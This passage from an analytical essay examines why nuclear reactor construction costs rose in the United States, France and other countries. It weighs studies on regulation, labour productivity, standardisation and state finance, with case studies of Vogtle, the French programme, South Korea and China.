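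American utilities bought several kinds of reactor, so an average across all plants could hide savings within each design. The researchers therefore looked separately at the four standard designs with more than 8,000 megawatts of installed capacity. Costs rose within all four, and the first plant was the cheapest in three and among the cheapest in the fourth. Buying the same reactor repeatedly was evidently not enough to lower costs, although plants with the same reactor still differed in their sites, their other buildings and the rules they had to meet.

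They then compared detailed cost estimates for a Westinghouse plant of one standard design in 1976 and 1987, using 61 separate accounts from an Energy Department database. Each account's share of the increase is

(cost in 1987 − cost in 1976) ÷ (total cost in 1987 − total cost in 1976)

Indirect costs made up 72 percent of the increase. The biggest contributors included engineering services, on-site supervisors, temporary buildings, and payroll insurance and taxes.

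The 72 percent does not measure regulation's share. The cost of redrawing a pipe layout counts as indirect whether a new rule or an earlier mistake made the change necessary. Regulation also raises direct costs, for instance when it requires thicker walls or more cable. In 1988, the database's compilers blamed a combination of spreading safety rules, owners' reactions to those rules, designs that engineers had not finished before construction began, and poor morale among workers.

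The fall in productivity is equally hard to attribute to any one cause. Eash-Gates and colleagues measured how much steel and concrete crews installed per hour of work. This rate fell by about 14 percent in American construction as a whole, but five to six times as fast at nuclear sites, with a steep drop between 1979 and 1980. The timing suggests that the new rules after Three Mile Island were responsible. However, a 1980 study of nuclear craft workers, which the Institute for Progress summarises, found that each worker lost 11 hours a week waiting for materials and tools, 8 hours to overcrowding and waiting for other crews, and nearly 6 hours redoing work. Either changing rules or poor site management could cause some of each kind of delay.

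### The containment building

To get closer to the causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor. They chose it because it has a simple shape, public design drawings and demanding safety requirements. For each main material, they calculated the direct cost per unit of electrical capacity as

(V ÷ Q) × (f × p + w ÷ v)

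Here V is the volume of the structure, Q is the plant's electrical capacity, f is the fraction of the volume that the material fills and p is the material's price. The last term is labour, where w is the hourly wage and v is the volume one worker installs per hour. If workers install half as much per hour, the labour cost per cubic metre doubles.

The containment building's dimensions did not change between 1976 and 1987, but its cost rose, mainly because workers installed 40 percent less steel and 50 percent less concrete per hour. Most of the increase up to 2017 came after 1987, when Westinghouse introduced its AP1000 reactor. This design depends less on operators in an emergency because air flowing between a steel vessel and a separate concrete shield cools the containment passively. The two layers no longer supported each other, so the steel had to be five times as thick.

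The researchers then assigned each change to a broader cause. They attributed roughly 30 percent of the increase between 1976 and 2017 to research and development, which includes the new design, and roughly another 30 percent to "process interference, safety", meaning inspections and quality checks that interrupt work on site. They attributed most of the rest to "worsening despite doing", meaning declines in workers' performance that no rule directly required.

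The 30 percent figure covers only the direct cost of one structure over four decades, and that structure accounted for only 3 to 4 percent of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987. Several writers have applied the figure too broadly. The Institute for Progress, for example, cites the study as showing that regulation caused at least 30 percent of the increase in plant costs between 1976 and 1988.

The 30 percent figure leaves out some of the effect of safety policy on the containment building. Westinghouse adopted the passive design partly for safety reasons, and inspections may have lowered morale, which the researchers counted as worsening rather than as an effect of safety policy. They also had to use judgement to divide the fall in productivity among several causes, relying on engineering knowledge and published documents, because nobody had recorded how many hours each cause had wasted.

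### Vogtle

The third and fourth reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, both AP1000s, are the best recent test. According to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert's *$1 Billion boondoggle; Votgle Nuclear Folly*, the state approved them in 2009 at an expected cost of $14 billion, with completion due in 2016 and 2017. They entered service in July 2023 and April 2024, and ended up costing more than $36.8 billion.

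Regulation contributed to the overrun. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC required new reactors to withstand the impact of an aircraft, and in 2009 Westinghouse had to change a containment design it had submitted for approval seven years earlier. The Institute for Progress also describes how a reform meant to protect utilities from late rule changes backfired. It let them get a single licence to build and operate a plant, but the licence covered a fully specified design, so even small changes on site needed further approval.

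Vogtle had many construction problems because its reactor design was hard to build. Designers had packed equipment so tightly that crews struggled to install it, and factory-made modules arrived late and out of specification. Misplaced reinforcing steel alone delayed the work by six months. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that crews at Vogtle and at a similar project in South Carolina placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed. The owner also had little reason to save money. An opinion piece in the trade magazine POWER blames Georgia's utility commission for letting the company pass most of the overrun on to its customers.

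Komanoff (2026), in *Nuclear Power*, puts most of the blame on the owner, Georgia Power, which he says had also mismanaged the first two Vogtle reactors in the 1980s. Komanoff has changed his position since 1981 and now supports building more plants. He and James Boucher forecast that new American reactors will have an average overnight cost, which excludes interest, of $8,200 per kilowatt or less. That is half of what he says Georgia Power spent, but his Vogtle figure may include interest. The Institute for Progress estimated in 2023 that Vogtle's overnight cost was about $8,000 per kilowatt and that financing nearly doubled it. By that estimate, Komanoff's future reactors would be no cheaper to build than Vogtle.

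It is hard to tell whether the builders of the two new reactors applied lessons from the third to the fourth. Crews worked on both at once, so the nine months between their openings are little evidence either way, and the combined cost doesn't show which reactor was cheaper.

President Trump's 2025 orders to speed up approvals and rewrite NRC rules are too recent to show what a large reactor costs under looser regulation, since even in the late 1960s the fastest American plants took at least four years to build. Forecasts of the savings deserve caution because estimates made before construction have a poor record. Utilities that began reactors in 1974 and 1975 expected an average overnight cost of $615 per kilowatt, about a quarter of what they eventually paid.

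### Whether the rules were worth it

Nordhaus thinks most of the later rules were not worth their cost. In his Breakthrough Institute essay, he points out that the Three Mile Island accident gave about two million people nearby an average radiation dose of only about 2 millirem, and that long-term studies found no detectable harm to public health. The plant had none of the safety systems that the NRC required afterwards.

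This is good evidence that the containment building worked, but the building was a safety measure. We also can't estimate how likely a worse accident was from one that ended well. Some early rules filled obvious gaps. The Institute for Progress notes that designers had not considered earthquakes until a utility proposed a plant near the San Andreas fault in California. It also notes that experts thought a meltdown was extraordinarily unlikely until one happened.

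The case against some of the quality-control rules is stronger. Nuclear plants use the same reinforcing steel as other buildings, yet quality control accounts for 41 percent of the cost of their structural steel and 23 percent of the cost of their concrete, according to an estimate the institute cites. At Diablo Canyon in California, moving a component a short distance to avoid a pipe could require an engineer's review, a new drawing and formal approval, while the crew worked elsewhere. The Cato Institute's *Nuclear Power Regulation* argues that such rules make each part as safe as possible, whether or not that makes the plant as a whole safer.

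Backfits cost much more than changes to a plant not yet started. The NRC may therefore have been right to require some changes only in new plants, unless the fault was serious enough to justify tearing out finished work in plants already under construction.

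## Do reactor costs rise in every country?

American data alone cannot show whether regulation or the technology made reactors expensive, because utilities built all the American plants under the same changing rules. Comparing other countries can help. If costs rose in countries that had no accident of their own, then a domestic accident isn't necessary for costs to rise. If costs rose under stable rules, American-style regulation isn't necessary either. A rise in every country, whatever its institutions, would point to the technology itself, perhaps its size and complexity. The comparison is only a partial test because regulators also respond to accidents abroad, and because wages, exchange rates and accounting rules differ between countries.

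### France

France is the best-documented case of stable regulation. Between 1971 and 1999 the state utility, Électricité de France (EDF), built 58 reactors of one basic type, at first under licence from the American manufacturer Westinghouse. It ordered them in batches and managed construction itself. Marcel Boiteux, who led EDF until 1987, recalled that the company saved engineers' suggested improvements for the next batch and changed nothing in the current one.

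The costs stayed secret until 2000, when the government published figures for the whole programme but not for each reactor. The energy researcher Arnulf Grubler (2009), in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, used EDF's yearly spending to work out what successive reactors had cost. He knew when construction of each reactor started and finished, and assumed that spending on it rose to a peak and then fell. From this he estimated the fraction of each reactor that EDF had paid for in a given year. The average cost for that year was

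cost per kilowatt = construction spending ÷ sum of (capacity of each reactor × fraction paid for that year)

For example, if EDF spent 20 billion francs in a year and built a fifth of each of ten 1,000-megawatt reactors, it built the equivalent of two reactors, or 2 million kilowatts, at 10,000 francs per kilowatt.

In 1998 francs, the cost of building French reactors rose from about 4,200 per kilowatt in 1974 to 7,000 in 1984 and 10,000 in 1990. The last four reactors cost about 14,500, roughly 3.5 times as much as the first ones. Grubler tried 24 combinations of data and assumptions, and the increase was always at least threefold. The estimate is least reliable for the last reactors, because EDF was building so little after 1990 that he had to average all the later years together. His figures also include interest.

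In the published article, *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010), Grubler called this rise in costs with experience "negative learning". He mainly blamed design changes. EDF wanted larger reactors, manufacturers wanted more French components, and the state's atomic energy agency wanted an entirely French reactor. EDF had also ordered too much capacity, so after 1981 it cut new orders and stretched out the remaining projects to keep skilled workers employed. Grubler thought safety improvements had little effect on costs.

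He suspected that costs rose partly because of the technology itself, since large plants built on site tend to become more complex as an industry gains experience. The French record is weaker evidence for this explanation than for the rise in costs, because EDF and the government chose to replace a proven design and stretch out construction, and they could have chosen otherwise.

### The audited French costs

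In 2012 the French national audit office, the Cour des Comptes, published overnight costs for each pair of reactors. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque used them in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (2012) to show that costs had risen much less than Grubler thought. In 2010 euros, the first pair, at Fessenheim, cost €836 per kilowatt and the last, at Civaux, cost €1,251, a 1.5-fold increase. This comparison understates the rise because the other pair of the final design, at Chooz, cost €1,635. The table shows the average for each type of reactor, which is a fairer guide, calculated from the audited costs. It also includes Grubler's construction times.

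| Reactor type | Size (megawatts) | Number built | Average construction time (months) | Average overnight cost (2010 euros per kilowatt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 900 | 6 | 63 | 874 |
| CP1 | 900 | 18 | 65 | 1,066 |
| CP2 | 900 | 10 | 67 | 1,124 |
| P4 | 1,300 | 8 | 78 | 1,276 |
| P'4 | 1,300 | 12 | 90 | 1,219 |
| N4 | 1,450 | 4 | 126 | 1,443 |

The average cost rose by 65 percent from the first reactor type to the last. Interest explains part of the difference from Grubler's estimate. If EDF paid in equal instalments at 5 percent interest, financing would add about 11 percent to the cost of a plant that took 63 months to build and 27 percent to one that took 126. The 65 percent rise would then become about 90 percent. Much of the remaining gap comes from the last reactors, whose audited costs are far below Grubler's estimates.

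There are some signs that EDF learned as it built more reactors of each type. For the P4, P'4 and N4 types, the first pair was the most expensive. But costs also varied widely for other reasons. The first two pairs of CP1 reactors at Gravelines cost about €840 per kilowatt, while the two pairs at Tricastin, built at much the same time, cost about €1,220.

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque estimated that each earlier reactor of the same type lowered the cost of the next by about 0.6 percent. That result is fragile because reactor size, construction time and EDF's total experience increased together, which makes their effects hard to separate. An ordinary regression on the 29 reactor pairs showed no significant learning effect. The effect became significant only when the researchers combined their seven explanatory variables into two composite ones. They also found that reactors with fewer unplanned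 shutdowns and outages had cost more to build, and concluded, unlike Grubler, that safety improvements had contributed to the rise in costs. But a plant's operating record also depends on its staff and maintenance.

Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2013), in *Nuclear reactors’ construction costs*, added engineering costs that the auditors had not broken down by plant. They found that French costs more than doubled, from €920 per kilowatt at Tricastin to €2,200 at Chooz, while American costs rose about 14-fold between the cheapest plant of the early 1970s and the most expensive of the late 1980s. Their Tricastin figure is lower than the audited one even though it should include more, so the costs of individual plants are not exact. The most plausible estimate for France is still a rough doubling, which is a substantial increase but well below Grubler's estimate.

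### Seven countries

France had no accident on the scale of Three Mile Island, and its costs still rose. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) examined whether this was typical in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*. They collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea, or 58 percent of all reactors ever built. Costs rose much less in many countries than in the United States, and in some places and periods they fell. They concluded that there is "no inherent cost escalation trend associated with nuclear technology".

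South Korea is their strongest case. According to Pielke's summary of their data, the country's first commercial reactor, begun in 1972, cost about $3,500 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. Costs fell to $1,690 for two reactors begun in 1997, then rose to between $1,762 and $2,061 for those begun from 2008 to 2013. These later reactors were larger, and they took longer to build, partly because of a scandal over the certification of parts.

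Japan's record is less encouraging. A tiny 10-megawatt demonstration reactor begun in 1960 cost about $12,400 per kilowatt, and an early reactor of British design cost about $6,500. Most of the reactors that followed through the late 1970s cost between $1,300 and $2,400, while those begun from the 1980s on cost roughly $2,200 to $5,700. Costs therefore fell steeply if the comparison begins with the early plants, but rose if it begins with the large commercial reactors of the 1970s.

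### The dispute over the data

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, who had all done earlier research in the field, criticized the study in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* (2016). Their first objection was that overnight costs leave out interest, even though construction times have lengthened. Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues made the same objection in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, noting that by the study's own figures, interest made up 46 percent of the upfront cost of an average American reactor.

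Lovering replied in Reimers's *A Conversation with Jessica Lovering* (2016) that financing differs so much between countries that including it would hide changes in construction costs. This is a good reason to use overnight costs when asking whether reactors need more labour and materials than they used to. But investors have to pay the interest, so overnight costs can't show that nuclear power was affordable. Adding interest probably wouldn't reverse the decline in South Korean costs, because the country's more recent reactors took between about 50 and 79 months to build, which is too short for financing at ordinary interest rates to cancel a fall of 40 percent or more.

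The critics also objected to including early demonstration plants, which were far smaller than modern reactors and used different technology. They are right, as the Japanese figures show. A fall in cost between a 10-megawatt prototype and a commercial plant is weak evidence of how costs change as a country keeps building commercial plants. But the objection doesn't apply to South Korea, which skipped the demonstration stage and imported large reactors from the start.

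The third objection concerned France, where Lovering and colleagues used the auditors' total of €73 billion. Koomey and colleagues argued that this left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and pre-opening costs, which would bring the overnight total to €83 billion. Including the €23 billion of interest that EDF reported would bring the total to €106 billion. The missing €10 billion belongs in any overnight cost, so Lovering and colleagues did understate French costs. But they may not have understated the increase, because adding the same percentage to every reactor's cost would leave the trend unchanged. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's figures suggest that the full increase was somewhat larger than Lovering and colleagues found, but well below Grubler's estimate.

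The South Korean figures came privately from the country's nuclear utility, and no outside auditor has checked them. Gilbert and colleagues found that the study gave the number of South Korean reactors as 24, 25, 26 and 28 in different places, although only 24 existed in 2014. They suspected that some of the costs were estimates for unfinished plants. The dates in Pielke's summary support that suspicion, since a reactor begun in 2013 that took at least 72 months to build can't have had a final cost in 2016. These dates cast doubt on the latest figures but not on the earlier fall in costs, which had ended with the reactors begun in 1997.

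Koomey and colleagues also complained that nobody could check the data because the researchers had not released them. Readers can now download the cost data from the Breakthrough Institute's summary of the study, *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. They can use the data to check the calculations, but not whether the utility reported its costs honestly.

The critics' most important point is that overnight costs rose after 1970 in nearly every country in the study except South Korea. Lovering accepted much of this in the interview, saying that costs rose in the United States, Germany, Canada and Japan. Nordhaus had already overstated the case in the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* by saying that only the United States showed evidence of dramatic escalation. Costs usually rose less in other countries, though, and the Institute for Progress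 notes that they levelled off in most countries after the 1980s.

South Korea's costs also fell from an unusually high level. Gilbert and colleagues point out that its recent reactors, at around $2,000 per kilowatt, cost about as much as the more expensive reactors that other countries began in the 1970s. South Korea may have been catching up with experienced builders more than finding a way to build reactors more cheaply than they had.

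Some of Gilbert and colleagues' other evidence concerns budget overruns rather than rising costs. In their own sample of 180 reactors, 97 percent went over budget, and the median overrun was 65 percent. But a reactor can cost the same as the previous one and still go over budget if the forecast was too low, a distinction that Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) rightly made in their rejoinder, *Apples and oranges*. Gilbert and colleagues more convincingly criticised the original study for not adjusting for the prices of labour and materials, since rising wages can hide gains in efficiency.

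The data therefore show that steep cost increases like those in the United States are not inevitable. But they are weak evidence that costs normally fall with experience, because the only long decline comes from one country's unaudited figures.

### China

China is a larger possible exception. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) compiles costs for a fleet that had reached 58 operating reactors by 2024. It found that construction costs had halved by the early 2000s and then remained largely stable. It compares this with roughly a tenfold increase in the United States and at least a doubling in France between the 1960s and the 2000s.

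They attribute the fall mainly to domestic suppliers. China first imported whole reactors, then made the simpler parts itself, and from 2005 began making more complex, safety-critical components. Some Chinese-made parts, including tubes, cranes and pumps, cost half as much as imported ones. Plants with a higher share of domestic content also had lower overnight costs.

The second finding is less conclusive than it looks. Domestic content rose over time, so its apparent effect could come from anything else that changed as the industry grew. Companies also calculate the share from the value of their contracts, so a plant that negotiates a lower price for its imports will have both a lower total cost and a higher domestic share, even if it buys no more from Chinese firms. In *Can China Break Nuclear Power’s Cost Curse* (2025), Liu acknowledges that the data can't separate the effects of wages,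 larger-scale manufacturing, financing and hidden subsidies.

Outsiders can only partly check the data. In a seminar, *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*, Liu explained that the costs came from news stories, industry reports, yearbooks, interviews and the environmental assessments that developers file with the government. No third party had audited them. Liu tried to use final costs, which can be well above planned ones. The Taishan plant, for example, cost 70 percent more than planned. The sources usually gave total investment, so Liu subtracted the interest, assuming a rate of 3.5 percent for every plant. If a company paid a higher rate, its overnight cost would be lower than the data show, and if it paid a lower rate, the cost would be higher.

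The international comparison has other weaknesses. Liu and colleagues have corrected their chart, which showed France's newest reactor, Flamanville 3, at about $4,000 per kilowatt. In 2025, French auditors put its overnight cost, which excludes interest, at more than $10,000. Liu's American figure may be too high. The seminar chart put the overnight cost of the new Vogtle reactors at about $15,000 per kilowatt, but Pielke gives about $10,800, so Liu's figure probably includes interest. These errors change the size of the gap with China, but China is still far cheaper.

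Liu found little evidence that Chinese builders learned to make the same reactor more cheaply. Builders showed no significant learning on one of the two main domestic designs. Costs fell for the other, but domestic content and the number of reactors per site were rising at the same time. Construction firms got faster at structural work as they gained experience, but installation firms got slower at fitting equipment, which differed between designs and became more complicated. The second reactor of a pair took about as long to build as the first. Most of the savings came with the first several reactors, and newer designs have since pushed costs up.

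### Standard designs, single builders and state finance

France, South Korea and China combined stable regulation with centralised building and strong state support. Their overall records can't show which of these mattered most, but changes within each country offer some clues.

Standard designs probably help, but they are not enough to stop costs rising. French costs rose mostly when EDF changed designs, and Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found that savings from experience were significant only when the same firm repeated the same design. But Eash-Gates and colleagues found that American costs rose even within standard designs. South Korea began with nine imported reactors of three different designs, and Nordhaus argues in his 2024 Breakthrough Institute essay that these cost about as much as many of the standardised ones that followed. Standardisation also means that a fault in one reactor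 may require repairs to all of them, which is why EDF had to replace the lids of many of its reactors.

A single experienced builder can apply lessons from one project to the next and refuse changes partway through. But EDF also managed the expensive N4 reactors and Flamanville 3. When it started Flamanville 3 in 2007, it was using a new, larger design and had not begun a reactor in France for many years. The regulator, newly independent, halted work for a few weeks in 2008 over the quality of concrete and steel. Because so many things changed at once, it is impossible to tell from the plant's cost which of them was to blame.

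State finance mainly affects interest costs, so it can't directly explain a fall in overnight costs. China's nuclear companies borrow at about 3 to 4 percent, and according to Nye's *State-Driven Nuclear Expansion is Winning Energy Race*, they also benefit from tax rebates and long-term contracts to sell electricity. The indirect effect may be larger, because steady orders give suppliers a reason to build factories and train workers. State support can also keep a programme going after demand has weakened. In the early 1980s EDF's debt was nearly twice its annual turnover, and it was still building reactors that France did not need.

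These comparisons suggest that regulation was not the only cause of rising costs. French costs roughly doubled even without the repeated changes to half-built plants that American utilities faced. But the American increase was so much larger that regulation could still explain much of it. Lovering also thinks standardisation made regulation cheaper. After Chernobyl, EDF could apply a small set of fixes across its fleet, whereas American utilities had needed different fixes for different plants after Three Mile Island. Some American projects still went well. The second reactor at St Lucie in Florida, which was under construction when the Three Mile Island accident happened, took six years and cost about $3,100 per kilowatt.

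The same design can also cost very different amounts in different countries. Liu estimates that China's newest domestic reactor costs about $2,000 per kilowatt at home and twice that in Pakistan, the only country China has exported reactors to. Since the design is the same, the difference must come from local conditions such as suppliers, skills and financing, or from the terms of the export deal.

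Even when regulation is stable and builders don't have to tear out finished work, reactors can cost more because regulators or designers demand more safety from the start. Nordhaus notes that Flamanville 3's design has two containment structures and four independent backup cooling systems, and needs about twice as much steel and cement per megawatt as any earlier commercial reactor. After the Fukushima accident, China switched to designs with more safety features, and its reactor costs rose.
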